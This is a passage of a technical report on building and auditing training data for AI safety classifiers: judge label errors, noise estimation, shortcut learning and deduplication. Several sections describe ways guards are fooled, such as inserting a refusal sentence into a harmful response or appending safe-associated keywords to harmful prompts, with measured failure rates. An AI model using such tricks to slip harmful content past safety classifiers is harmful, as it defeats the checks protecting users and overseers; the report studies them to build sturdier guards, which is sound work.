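The overall agreement rates are high because most of the 1,050 responses were plainly safe and the raters agreed on them. They agreed less about which responses were harmful. Annotator 1 marked 161 responses as harmful, Annotator 2 marked 103, and the judge marked 163. These totals and the agreement rates imply that Annotator 1 confirmed 138 of the judge's 163 flags (85%), while Annotator 2 confirmed only 94 (58%). If those flags are typical of the whole corpus, Annotator 1 would overturn about 235 of its 1,535 harmful labels, and Annotator 2 about 650.

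Other studies suggest that a judge validated on one kind of harm may do badly on another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also found that judges often disagreed with each other about the same output.

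Judges can also mistake tone for harm. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in new styles while keeping their meaning. Llama Guard wrongly flagged six more of every 100 safe responses when they were retold as stories, although the change of style had almost no effect on human verdicts. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that most judges barely reacted to text added around an unchanged reply, but that purely tonal additions still flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts from the most susceptible judges.

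### Small error rates when harm is rare

A judge that labels most responses correctly can still produce a "harmful" set that consists mostly of safe responses. About 3.6% of Mishra and colleagues' training pairs were harmful. Suppose a team samples 10,000 responses at that rate, and its judge misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The judge would flag 324 harmful responses and 482 safe ones, so about 60% of the "harmful" set would be mislabeled.

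| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks harmful | 324 | 482 | 806 |
| Judge marks safe | 36 | 9,158 | 9,194 |
| Total | 360 | 9,640 | 10,000 |

Only 324 of the 806 responses marked harmful (40%) are actually harmful, while 36 of the 9,194 marked safe are mislabeled. Most of the "harmful" examples used to train a classifier on this data would therefore be safe responses, mostly ones that the judge found suspicious. Many teams also repeat the rare class during training so that the classifier doesn't ignore it. Mishra and colleagues tried this, raising the harmful share to 20%. In the example, reaching 20% would require repeating each of the 806 responses nearly three times, including the 482 that are mislabeled.

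The 5% is invented but plausible. In Mishra and colleagues' audit, the judge flagged 2.8% of the responses that Annotator 1 considered safe and 7.3% of those that Annotator 2 did. The rate of such flags must be lower across their full corpus, because the judge flagged only 3.66% of all responses. It flagged 15.5% of the audited ones, so the audit sample must have contained an unusually high share of harmful or doubtful cases.

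If 5,000 of the 10,000 responses were harmful, 95% of the same judge's flags would be right. Its misses would then be the bigger problem, since 500 of the 5,250 responses marked safe would be harmful. A given judge's "harmful" labels are therefore more accurate when a recipe asks for equal numbers of harmful and safe responses than when responses are repeatedly sampled from a well-behaved model. Teams that choose repeated sampling for its realism have to do more checking.

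The check that takes the least work is for people to read every response the judge flagged. In the example, they would read 806 responses instead of 10,000, which would remove the false alarms but leave the 36 misses. A second judge could check the flagged responses instead. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both judges would flag about 316 responses, 92% of them correctly, and requiring both flags would miss 68 harmful responses. A second judge would help much less if both judges made mistakes on the same responses.

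### Finding errors by asking the neighbours

Researchers can use embeddings to look for label errors without rereading the data. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used them to correct an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 datasets. The method assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours in embedding space all have the same true label.

1. **The neighbour vote.** For each text, the method counts the labels of its $k$ nearest neighbours and compares the result with the text's own label. Suppose that a response has the label "unsafe" and that eight of its ten neighbours have the label "safe". The vote is the vector (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.24 with (0, 1), which stands for "unsafe", and 0.97 with (1, 0), which stands for "safe". A low score for the recorded label makes that label suspect.
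2. **The noise transition matrix.** This table gives the probability that a text of each true class received each label. For two classes it has two unknowns: $a$, the chance that a truly unsafe text has the label "unsafe", and $b$, the chance that a truly safe text does.
3. **The cutoff.** From the matrix and the size of each class, Bayes' rule gives the expected share of wrong labels among those marked "unsafe", and likewise for "safe". The method then flags that share of each class, starting with the lowest scores.

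The surprising step is the second, because it estimates error rates without any correct labels to compare against. It does so by counting how often neighbours agree. Let $p$ be the share of texts that are truly unsafe. If three neighbouring texts share a true label and their recorded labels err independently, the chances that one, two or all three of them have the label "unsafe" are

$$P_1 = pa + (1-p)b$$
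$$P_2 = pa^2 + (1-p)b^2$$
$$P_3 = pa^3 + (1-p)b^3$$

The left-hand sides can be counted in the data, leaving three equations in three unknowns. For BeaverTails, Zhu and colleagues estimated that 11.1% of truly unsafe conversations were labeled "safe" and 15.4% of truly safe ones were labeled "unsafe". These rates imply that about 13% of the labels were wrong, though the method changed only 6.96% of the labels.

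The 13% is close to the 10% that the crowdworkers' disagreement implied, possibly because the two estimates measure much the same thing. The larger BeaverTails release repeats each question and answer, so unless Zhu and colleagues removed the copies, many texts' nearest neighbours were copies of the same text. Copies share a true label, so BeaverTails is an easy case for the method.

The 6.16% average covers 11 datasets, but seven of them are different labels, such as "insult" and "threat", on one collection of about two million online comments written by people. The four datasets of conversations with AI models average 9.7%, and the two highest figures come from datasets where the researchers' preparation added errors. For one of these, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each the label of the whole conversation. This gave the label "harmful" to an exchange in which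 a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help.

The method changed 6.16% of the labels, but many of the changes may have been mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had people recheck 1,000 comments that the method had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't. The checkers found the original label wrong for 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones. Flagged labels were thus about twice as likely to be wrong, but the checkers still agreed with the original label on most flagged comments.

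Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a hit rate of 69%, since 415 of the 604 errors were among the flagged comments. That rate applies only to a sample in which half the comments are flagged. In the full collection, the method flagged 4.82% of the toxicity labels. At the error rates above, it would catch only about a tenth of the errors these checkers would find.

Even so, the cleaning helped. On the rechecked comments, BERT, a small language model, reached an F1 of 53.9 after training on the cleaned labels, compared with 47.3 after training on the originals. The gain was much smaller on BeaverTails, where BERT's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.1%, measured only on conversations where the original and cleaned labels agreed.

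### Why the neighbour vote fails on contrastive pairs

Contrastive pairs deliberately violate the assumption that neighbours share a true label. In 50 correctly labelled rollouts of the limescale question, for example, 45 might give safe advice and 5 might add the bleach. The answers are so similar that each one's ten nearest neighbours are probably other answers to the same question. A bleach answer then has at most four other bleach answers among its ten neighbours, so at least six of the votes are "safe". The method would therefore treat all five harmful labels as suspect. It might change them to "safe" or remove the examples, which the team had sampled 50 times to find.

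The estimate of the noise also fails, for example on a dataset of correctly labelled pairs in which each response's nearest neighbour has the opposite label. Half the responses are unsafe, so $P_1$ is 0.5, but a response and its nearest neighbour are never both unsafe, so $P_2$ is 0. No values of $p$, $a$ and $b$ can produce this, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so $P_2$ must be at least 0.25 when $P_1$ is 0.5. It reaches 0.25 only when $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, so the closest fit to this correctly labelled dataset implies that its labels are random.

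Zhu and colleagues got almost exactly this result on a real dataset. Anthropic's harmlessness data consists of pairs of conversations, most of which differ only in the last response, and people marked which of the two was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". The estimated matrix was 50.2% to 49.8% in both rows. They blame the splitting, since both conversations in a pair can be harmful, and in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) judged 43.7% of a sample of the preferred responses to be harmful. But the pairs are so similar that the matrix could have come out the same even if every label had been right. BERT scored 49.7%, no better than chance, after training on the original labels. That is some evidence that the labels are bad, though a small model might also fail to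 learn such fine differences from good labels.

On paired data, it is safer to use the neighbour vote to choose which labels a person should review than to use it to change labels. A team could also exclude other responses to the same prompt from the vote, but the remaining neighbours would then be responses to different prompts, so their labels would be weaker evidence about the response being checked.

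### Deleting, relabelling or asking a person

Many teams delete items when two sources disagree on the label. *Shieldstral* relabelled its public datasets with a language model and removed samples where the new label contradicted the existing one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) has several judges vote on each item and removes it if they contradict its label with enough confidence. It also removes any item labelled unsafe in which the judges don't find the harm.

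Deletion removes real errors, but it also removes correct labels that the second model disagrees with, and those will mostly be hard cases. Suppose that all 1,000 labels in a dataset are correct, that 100 of the responses are hard to judge, and that the second model is right on 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The filter deletes 18 easy responses (2%) and 30 hard ones (30%) without removing any errors. The hard cases that survive are the ones the second model already gets right, so the new classifier will tend to make the same mistakes as that model. The rule about unsafe items makes this worse, because it deletes the harmful examples that the judges fail to recognize as harmful.

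Deleting disputed responses from a test set also inflates the classifier's scores, because the classifier is then tested only on cases where two raters agreed.

The alternative is to have people decide the disputed cases. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used three judges from different companies to relabel 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. They accepted a label only if all three judges agreed both on whether the sample was unsafe and on which categories it violated. This settled 20,133 samples, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Deleting those instead would have removed 38% of the data. Some of the disputes were only about categories, so the judges disagreed about safety on fewer than 38% of samples. No person reviewed the samples on which all three judges agreed, so any mistakes the judges shared would remain in the labels.

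Relabelling by a stronger model falls in between. *Protect* (2025) found that many labels in public datasets reflected keywords rather than meaning, and used a "teacher" model to propose new labels, with an explanation for each. Labels could change in either direction. Allowing only changes from safe to unsafe would have kept the false alarms that keywords cause. Relabelling keeps the hard cases in the dataset, but every changed label depends on the teacher's judgement.

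A full human audit is the most thorough check, and can be feasible for a test set. For *ATBench* (2026), five researchers reread all 1,000 records of AI agents at work, after automatic filters had removed the obvious errors, and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels. That error rate, 0.5%, is far lower than any of the figures above. However, the reviewers were checking whether the existing label was justified, and people are more likely to agree with a label if they see it before making their own judgment.

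### Errors and disagreements about policy

All of these methods treat a disputed label as a possible error, but a label is wrong only if it departs from the written policy, and policies differ. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, an answer that wrongly describes the events of 6 January 2021 as a presidential election in Ukraine is safe, because the false claim has no bearing on safety, law or morality. WildGuard's guidelines list content that spreads false information as harmful, with no such exception, so an annotator could correctly mark the same answer safe for BeaverTails and harmful for WildGuard. If a team merges the two datasets without relabelling, it trains its classifier on contradictory labels that correcting annotation errors will not reconcile.

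For this reason, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes relabelling three datasets, including BeaverTails, under new criteria. The number of labels that change measures how much the two policies differ, not how careless the original annotators were. The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' recheck of online comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original raters had called it toxic. A checker who answers yes or no isn't applying that rule, so some of the apparent errors probably come from the cutoff.

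Policy differences also distort comparisons between classifiers. The released version of Llama Guard 3 classified 70% of Mo and colleagues' test samples correctly, and its accuracy rose to 88% after training on their labels. Much of the gain must come from learning a new definition of harm, as when Mishra and colleagues retrained the same guard. Here, the new definition includes an agent's unauthorised actions.

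To tell errors from disagreements, the team can return disputed items to the annotators and ask which clause of the policy decides each one. If they now agree, the original label was an error. If they cite different clauses, or none, the policy has a gap, and the team has to write a rule and apply it to every similar response. For the limescale answer without a warning, the rule might be that an omission counts as harm only when following the advice as written would be dangerous.

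Some cases will still be doubtful. *DT-Guard* (2026) compared new labels with the original ones, settled differences by repeated voting and expert review, and kept a third label, "borderline", alongside "safe" and "unsafe". The third label preserves information that a forced choice would lose, and it lets whoever deploys the classifier decide whether to block borderline responses. It also gives annotators an easy way to avoid hard decisions, so a team has to monitor how often they use it.

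A judge may not follow a revised policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges tested in five languages largely kept to the boundary they had learned in training, whatever custom policy they were given. A judge could therefore agree well with people on an ordinary sample, where most policies give the same answer, and still mislabel the cases that a team wrote its own policy to cover. The human check needs to include plenty of those cases.

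## What does a classifier learn by mistake from generated pairs?

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when every label is right. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine harm. In training, the classifier only has to match the labels, so it can use any feature that predicts them. If every harmful answer about limescale in a dataset began with "Sure" and no safe one did, a classifier could label the whole set correctly by checking the first word, without learning anything about bleach.

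Once a classifier has learned a shortcut, further training does little to replace it. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, where the loss on each example is $-\ln q$ and $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The size of the correction from each example is roughly proportional to $1-q$. Early in training, $q$ is about 0.5. If a shortcut raises it to 0.99, the correction shrinks to a fiftieth of its earlier size, even though the example still contains evidence about what makes a response dangerous. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives a similar account of safety training for reasoning models, in which the model learns to rely on formatting and trigger words early and little signal remains for learning to recognise harmful intent.

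Only the examples that contradict the shortcut keep producing large corrections, so it matters how many of them a dataset contains.

### The refusal shortcut

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues counted such examples in two datasets, looking only among responses to harmful prompts. For WildGuardMix, the builders had asked models for matched refusals and compliances. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

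| Response and its label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". A rule that labels every refusal unharmful and every compliance harmful would match 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train. Its only errors in WildGuardMix would be on harmless compliances. But a refusal can still contain harmful material, and WildGuard's annotation guidelines allow for this.

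To test whether guards had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues took harmful responses from test sets and inserted a sentence declining the request. They left the rest of the text unchanged, so the response was as harmful as before. They tried three such sentences, based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix. They counted a failure when a guard labeled the original response harmful but labeled it "unharmful" after at least one of the three sentences was inserted.

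Any inserted text might change a classifier's output, so they also tested three control sentences: an introduction to the requested information, a remark that the topic raises safety issues, and an unrelated fact. The table gives failures as a share of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set, with the sentence placed at the start of each response.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences | Difference (points) |
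|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% | 37.0 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% | 16.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% | 10.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% | 13.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% | 2.1 |
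| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% | 0.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% | 1.4 |

WildGuard-7B had classified only 67% of the original responses as harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct classifications. The two guards trained on Aegis2 data failed about 5% of the time, but the control sentences caused nearly as many failures, so hardly any of that 5% is due to refusal.

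The sentence also causes failures when it comes at the end of a response. On the Aegis2 test set, WildGuard-7B failed on 55% of harmful responses with the sentence at the start and 59% with it at the end. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the rates were 8% and 39%. The failure rate also depends on the wording. When Feng and colleagues built up a refusal piece by piece, WildGuard-7B's failure rate rose with each addition, from 7% for a bare apology to 38% for an apology followed by a complete refusal. A fragment that mentioned the request without declining it caused no failures.

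Many of these failures occur even though the guard correctly labels the response as complying with the request, so misclassifying the whole response as a refusal doesn't explain them all. This can be checked in the five guards that also output a refusal label. When an inserted sentence changed WildGuard-7B's harm label, it also changed the refusal label in 62% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

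### How far the training data explains it

Unlike the other two datasets, Aegis2 adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses that go beyond direct refusals, written by the open model Gemma-2-27B. Some offer a different kind of help, some explain why the request is dangerous, and some redirect the conversation. Every refusal in such data may still be labelled safe, but refusals no longer make up nearly all the safe responses to harmful prompts, so a classifier has to learn more than how to detect refusals to recognise the rest.

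That would explain the results, but the evidence is a correlation across nine models. The guards also differ in base model, size and training method, and four have undisclosed training data. Size clearly matters, since the smaller guard in each of three families failed 6 to 7 points more often than the larger one, averaged over both test sets and all three positions. A direct test would be to train the same guard with and without the 5,200 responses, or to add harmful responses containing refusals to WildGuardMix and see whether the failures disappeared.

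General-purpose language models can have the same weakness when they judge safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 such models from 2023 and 2024 two copies of one response, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right answer is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83, while Command R favoured the unaltered copy by 49. When the judges compared different responses from two models, adding an apology moved the overall win rate by at most 15 points. The more recent judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were mostly steadier, but a team that labels its responses with an older judge could still introduce the refusal shortcut through its labels.

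### Repairing a trained guard

Feng and colleagues also found a way to weaken the shortcut without retraining the guard. They assumed that some of the guard's components contribute much more to the shortcut than to the rest of its work. These components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual neurons in the layers between the attention layers.

1. They froze the guard's parameters and gave every component an on/off switch.
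2. They collected up to 300 cases in which an inserted refusal had changed a correct verdict, along with 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances.
3. They searched for a setting of the switches that divides the model into two parts. The part left on has to reproduce the guard's normal output on the ordinary examples. The part switched off, run by itself, has to reproduce the mistaken verdicts. A penalty keeps the switched-off part small.
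4. They permanently disabled the switched-off components, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total depending on the guard.

The GuardReasoner models' written reasoning would have complicated this comparison, so the test for those models instead compared an inserted refusal that caused the guard to misclassify with one that didn't.

They repaired seven guards, leaving out the two trained on Aegis2 data because those had little to repair. The mean failure rate with the sentence at the start fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard-7B's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, while GuardReasoner-1B still failed on 11.70%. The repair used only sentences at the start, but the mean failure rate with the sentence at the end also fell, from 12.17% to 2.82%. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the repair, the failure rate with the sentence at the start fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The guards could still recognise real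 refusals, and their F1 on that task changed by at most 2.11 points.

Mean F1 for harm barely moved either (75.26 to 74.96), despite a shift towards flagging more. Llama Guard 3 1B's recall rose from 64% to 77% while its F1 fell from 66.8 to 65.3, which implies that its precision fell from about 70% to 56%. Some of its apparent resistance to refusals may therefore come from flagging more text as harmful in general. The tests after the repair also reused the three sentences that had guided it. They are good evidence that the repair carries over to other positions and datasets, but they don't show whether it works on refusals worded differently.

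### Keywords and sentence form

Generated prompts have shortcuts of their own, and most response classifiers read the prompt too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safe prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. They measured how strongly each word $w$ goes with a label $y$ using local mutual information:

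$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts are safe, and that "how" appears in 200 prompts, 180 of them safe. The score of "how" for "safe" is 0.18 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.106. A word that appears in only ten prompts, all of them safe, scores 0.007. The highest scores go to common words that appear mostly under one label, which are the most useful to a classifier. In WildGuard's data, the five highest-scoring tokens for "safe" included the question mark, "what" and "how".

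Tasawong and colleagues then appended up to 100 of these safe-associated words to each of 683 harmful prompts. Nvidia's guard NemoGuard accepted 135 of the modified prompts, and WildGuard accepted 20. Based on their recall on the same benchmark, they would have accepted about 40 and 5 of the original prompts, respectively. In the opposite test, meaningless strings of harmful-associated words caused more false alarms than strings of random words.

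These effects are real but limited. On XSTest, a benchmark of innocent prompts with alarming vocabulary and harmful prompts that resemble them, the harmful prompts contain far more safe-associated words than harmful-associated ones. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them, which it could not have done by counting keywords. Its precision varied more, from 98.4% on XSTest, where safe prompts have much the same mix of keywords as in training, to 39.9% on OR-Bench, where the mix is different. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the proportion of harmful prompts, so the gap in precision can't be attributed to keywords alone.

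Subtracting the influence of keywords after training can reduce a classifier's recall. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original's. At full strength on harm-associated words, this raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Many harmful prompts do contain such words, and the classifier had been using them to catch some of those prompts.

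### Deleting the easiest examples

A team can instead remove the examples that teach the shortcut before training starts. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEA-Guard* for a guard covering eight languages used in Southeast Asia. They used a bag-of-words model, which represents a text by the words it contains, ignoring their order, and weighted each word using local mutual information.

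In each round, the procedure scores every example by how confidently the bag-of-words model predicts its recorded label. It deletes the top 0.2%, recalculates the weights and repeats, for up to 100 rounds. It stops early once the model's confidence is close to chance and no longer falling. This cut each language from 1 million examples to 870,000 in about 70 rounds. Many of the deleted examples follow repeated templates, so the procedure also removes some duplication.

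The guard performed about as well on the smaller dataset as on the full one, so the deleted examples were largely redundant. However, *SEA-Guard* doesn't compare how much the two versions of the guard rely on keywords, so it isn't clear that the filter achieved its main purpose.

Deletion also can't supply examples that the dataset never had. If 900 refusals are safe and 10 are harmful, deleting 800 of the safe ones raises the harmful share from 1% to 9%, so the harmful ones have more influence on training. But WildGuardMix has no refusals labelled harmful, so the remaining refusals would all be safe however many were deleted. A team using such a dataset has to generate the missing combination, for example by asking for limescale answers that first decline to help and then recommend the bleach anyway. It would also need safe answers that begin the same way.

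### Recognising the dataset or the generator

A classifier trained on several merged datasets can learn to predict an example's label from the dataset it came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including both attacks on AI systems and benign prompts. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier that recognises any of those eleven can infer the label.

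Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. The result was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn and used as the test. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mixed malicious and benign prompts, so datasets with a single label don't fully explain the drop.

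The activations contain ample information about which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 89.1% of the time from the raw activations, and 96.6% of the time after another network, a sparse autoencoder, had split them into more interpretable features. To delete this information, Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguished the datasets, but accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 points. The effect of removing the distinguishing directions varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another.

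The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, though Fomin describes the result as "not proof of causal entanglement". Switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the overall score by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carried the same information. None of seven standard corrections, including reweighting the datasets, improved the score by more than 0.7 points. These results are for prompts, and the numbers may not hold for responses. But they favour building each dataset with both labels from the start over cleaning up a merged dataset afterwards.

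A harm classifier could also learn to recognize which model wrote a response, if the harmful and safe responses come from different mixes of models. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell which of seven models had written a text with 98.7% accuracy. Rewriting can hide these stylistic cues, at least from a detector that has learned the original styles. One such detector's accuracy fell to 9.4%, worse than guessing among seven models, after the texts were rewritten in a different style. These experiments didn't train harm classifiers, so they show that the cues are available but not how heavily a harm classifier would rely on them.

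### Testing with a bag of words

The easiest check is to train a bag-of-words model on the team's own pairs and see how well it does. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security*, using the kind of data on which activation probes had looked nearly perfect, with malicious prompts from one dataset and benign prompts from another. The probes scored above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Because these counts were usually enough to separate the two sets of prompts, the probes' high scores were weak evidence that they had learned to recognise harm.

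All responses to the same source prompt have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) has 563,216 prompt-response pairs but only 9,968 source prompts, because 16 models answered under several kinds of attack. With a random split, a classifier could recognise a source prompt from training and repeat the label it had seen there. The paper therefore splits the data by source prompt.

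A high bag-of-words score shows that vocabulary predicts the label, but the full classifier may not rely on vocabulary, and relying on it may not be a mistake. In the limescale pair, the word "bleach" identifies the harmful answer, and bleach is also what makes that answer harmful. A low score doesn't rule out spurious cues, because the bag-of-words model ignores word order, layout and anything else that word counts don't capture.

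### Swapping the surface and keeping the content

Changing one surface feature of a text while keeping its content fixed shows whether a classifier's label depends on that feature. Feng and colleagues added a safe-looking feature to harmful text. Wang and colleagues instead kept the grammatical form of harmful prompts and had GPT-4o replace the harmful part with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When GPT-4o reworded a sample of them to break up the sentence form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes had largely been responding to the form.

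Small changes in verdict may be noise, and *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) shows a good way to account for it. The study tested guards that judge an AI agent's next action, translating only the user's request and keeping everything else, including the action, identical. It also included a placebo version in which only the spacing changed, and ran the guards accessed as hosted services three times. The effect of translation is measured by how many more verdicts change under translation than under the placebo. Two judge models and human reviewers checked that the rewritten requests still asked for the same thing, which any swap test needs to do.

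Their results also show the swap test's main weakness, which is that it can expose only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Rewording the requests in English changed at most 1.4 points more verdicts than the placebo did in any general-purpose model used as a guard. Translating them into Swahili and Amharic changed 7.2 points more in one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. A team that had tried only English rewording would have passed that model. The test also doesn't show whether a model's dependence on a shortcut came from the pairs or from the base model's earlier training.

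If rewording does change the verdicts, the reworded texts can become training data. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six open guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases of the same text. This reduced the variation in scores between paraphrases by about 58% and raised benchmark accuracy by about 2.5% on average. The target score must be chosen carefully, because training the guards towards the mean or median score of each set of paraphrases could make them less safe.

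### Leaving out a source

Holding out an entire dataset or generator can catch shortcuts that nobody has thought of, if they are specific to that source. The team trains the classifier on all sources but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each source. When the source is a generator, the team has to leave out both its harmful and its safe responses. The drop from the ordinary test score estimates how much of that score depended on familiarity with the sources. The drop can be large. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, probes that scored about 99% on data like their training data caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a dataset they weren't trained on.

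But the drop has several possible causes. An unseen dataset may cover different topics, apply a different policy or simply be harder. In their final test, Jeon and colleagues changed the datasets and some of the models at once, so the results can't show which change caused any fall in performance. Two of the four models in that test had also written training responses. The test's labels were copied from the prompts, which makes them unreliable for judging responses.

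Testing on a held-out source won't detect a shortcut that every source shares. Refusals are almost always safe in both WildGuardMix and GR-Train, so a guard that learned from one to label refusals safe would do well on the other, and only inserting a refusal into a response would reveal the shortcut. If all the responses come from the one model that the classifier will monitor, there is no other source to hold out. The team can instead hold out groups of prompts, or all the responses produced by one sampling instruction, which would at least show whether the classifier has learned the quirks of that instruction.

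## How are near-duplicates removed without losing the contrast?

A near-duplicate repeats another example with small changes of wording. The safe half of a good contrastive pair also differs only slightly in wording from the harmful half, but the difference reverses the label. A filter that ignores labels will therefore delete many of the pairs that took the most work to get.

### Why a model's outputs repeat

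Sampling one prompt many times produces fewer different answers than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1.0, and compared the embeddings of the answers. The average cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection. At a temperature of 2.0, with a sampling rule that excludes very unlikely tokens, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8. Answers to a factual question like the limescale one are probably even more uniform, and a lower temperature makes any model repeat itself more.

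Some of that similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers to one prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But a team that removed everything above 0.8 would delete many answers that differ in substance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a team can prevent some repetition before deleting any answers.

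Templates create more near-duplicates when a team generates data from a policy, because thousands of examples come from a few instructions. Refusals repeat the most. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a filter that catches refusals among machine-translated prompts by comparing each text with 16 stock refusal phrases. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, even across languages, while genuine content scored between 0.40 and 0.61.

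### What repetition does to a dataset

Every copy of an example adds its own correction during training. If 40 of 50 limescale answers reword one piece of advice, that advice has about 40 times the influence of an answer that appears once. The dataset also looks larger than it is, since the 40 answers contain little more information than one.

Copies can also leak from the training set into the test set, which inflates scores. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that 4.6% of the validation documents in C4, a large collection of web text, had a near-duplicate in the training set, as did 14.35% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Safety data has the same problem. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails evaluation prompts overlapped with the source of its safety training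 text, 185 of them word for word. Only 2 of 520 prompts overlapped in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so a team has to check each benchmark separately.

### Matching the wording

The method that needs the least computation standardises details such as spacing, then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each text. Texts that are identical after standardising have the same hash, so one pass through the data finds them all, but it misses texts that differ by even one word.

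Lee and colleagues also deleted any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurred elsewhere. This catches copying inside otherwise different documents, but it is of little use on short texts. In a dataset of single news sentences, 90% of the entries had fewer than 50 tokens, and many refusals are just as short.

Word-overlap measures allow for small changes. The usual one is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of word sequences two texts share by the number of different sequences in both together:

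$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Take three short answers to the limescale question, and count pairs of adjacent words:

- **Safe:** "Apply the descaler, wait an hour, scrub and rinse."
- **Harmful:** "Apply the descaler, add bleach, wait an hour, scrub and rinse."
- **Harmful, reworded:** "Put on descaler and bleach, leave for sixty minutes, then brush and flush."

The safe answer and the first harmful one share 7 of 11 distinct word pairs, so their Jaccard index is 0.64. The two harmful answers share no word pairs, so their index is 0. A filter based on word overlap would therefore flag the contrasting pair that the team wants to keep, while missing the repeated harmful answer that it wants to remove.

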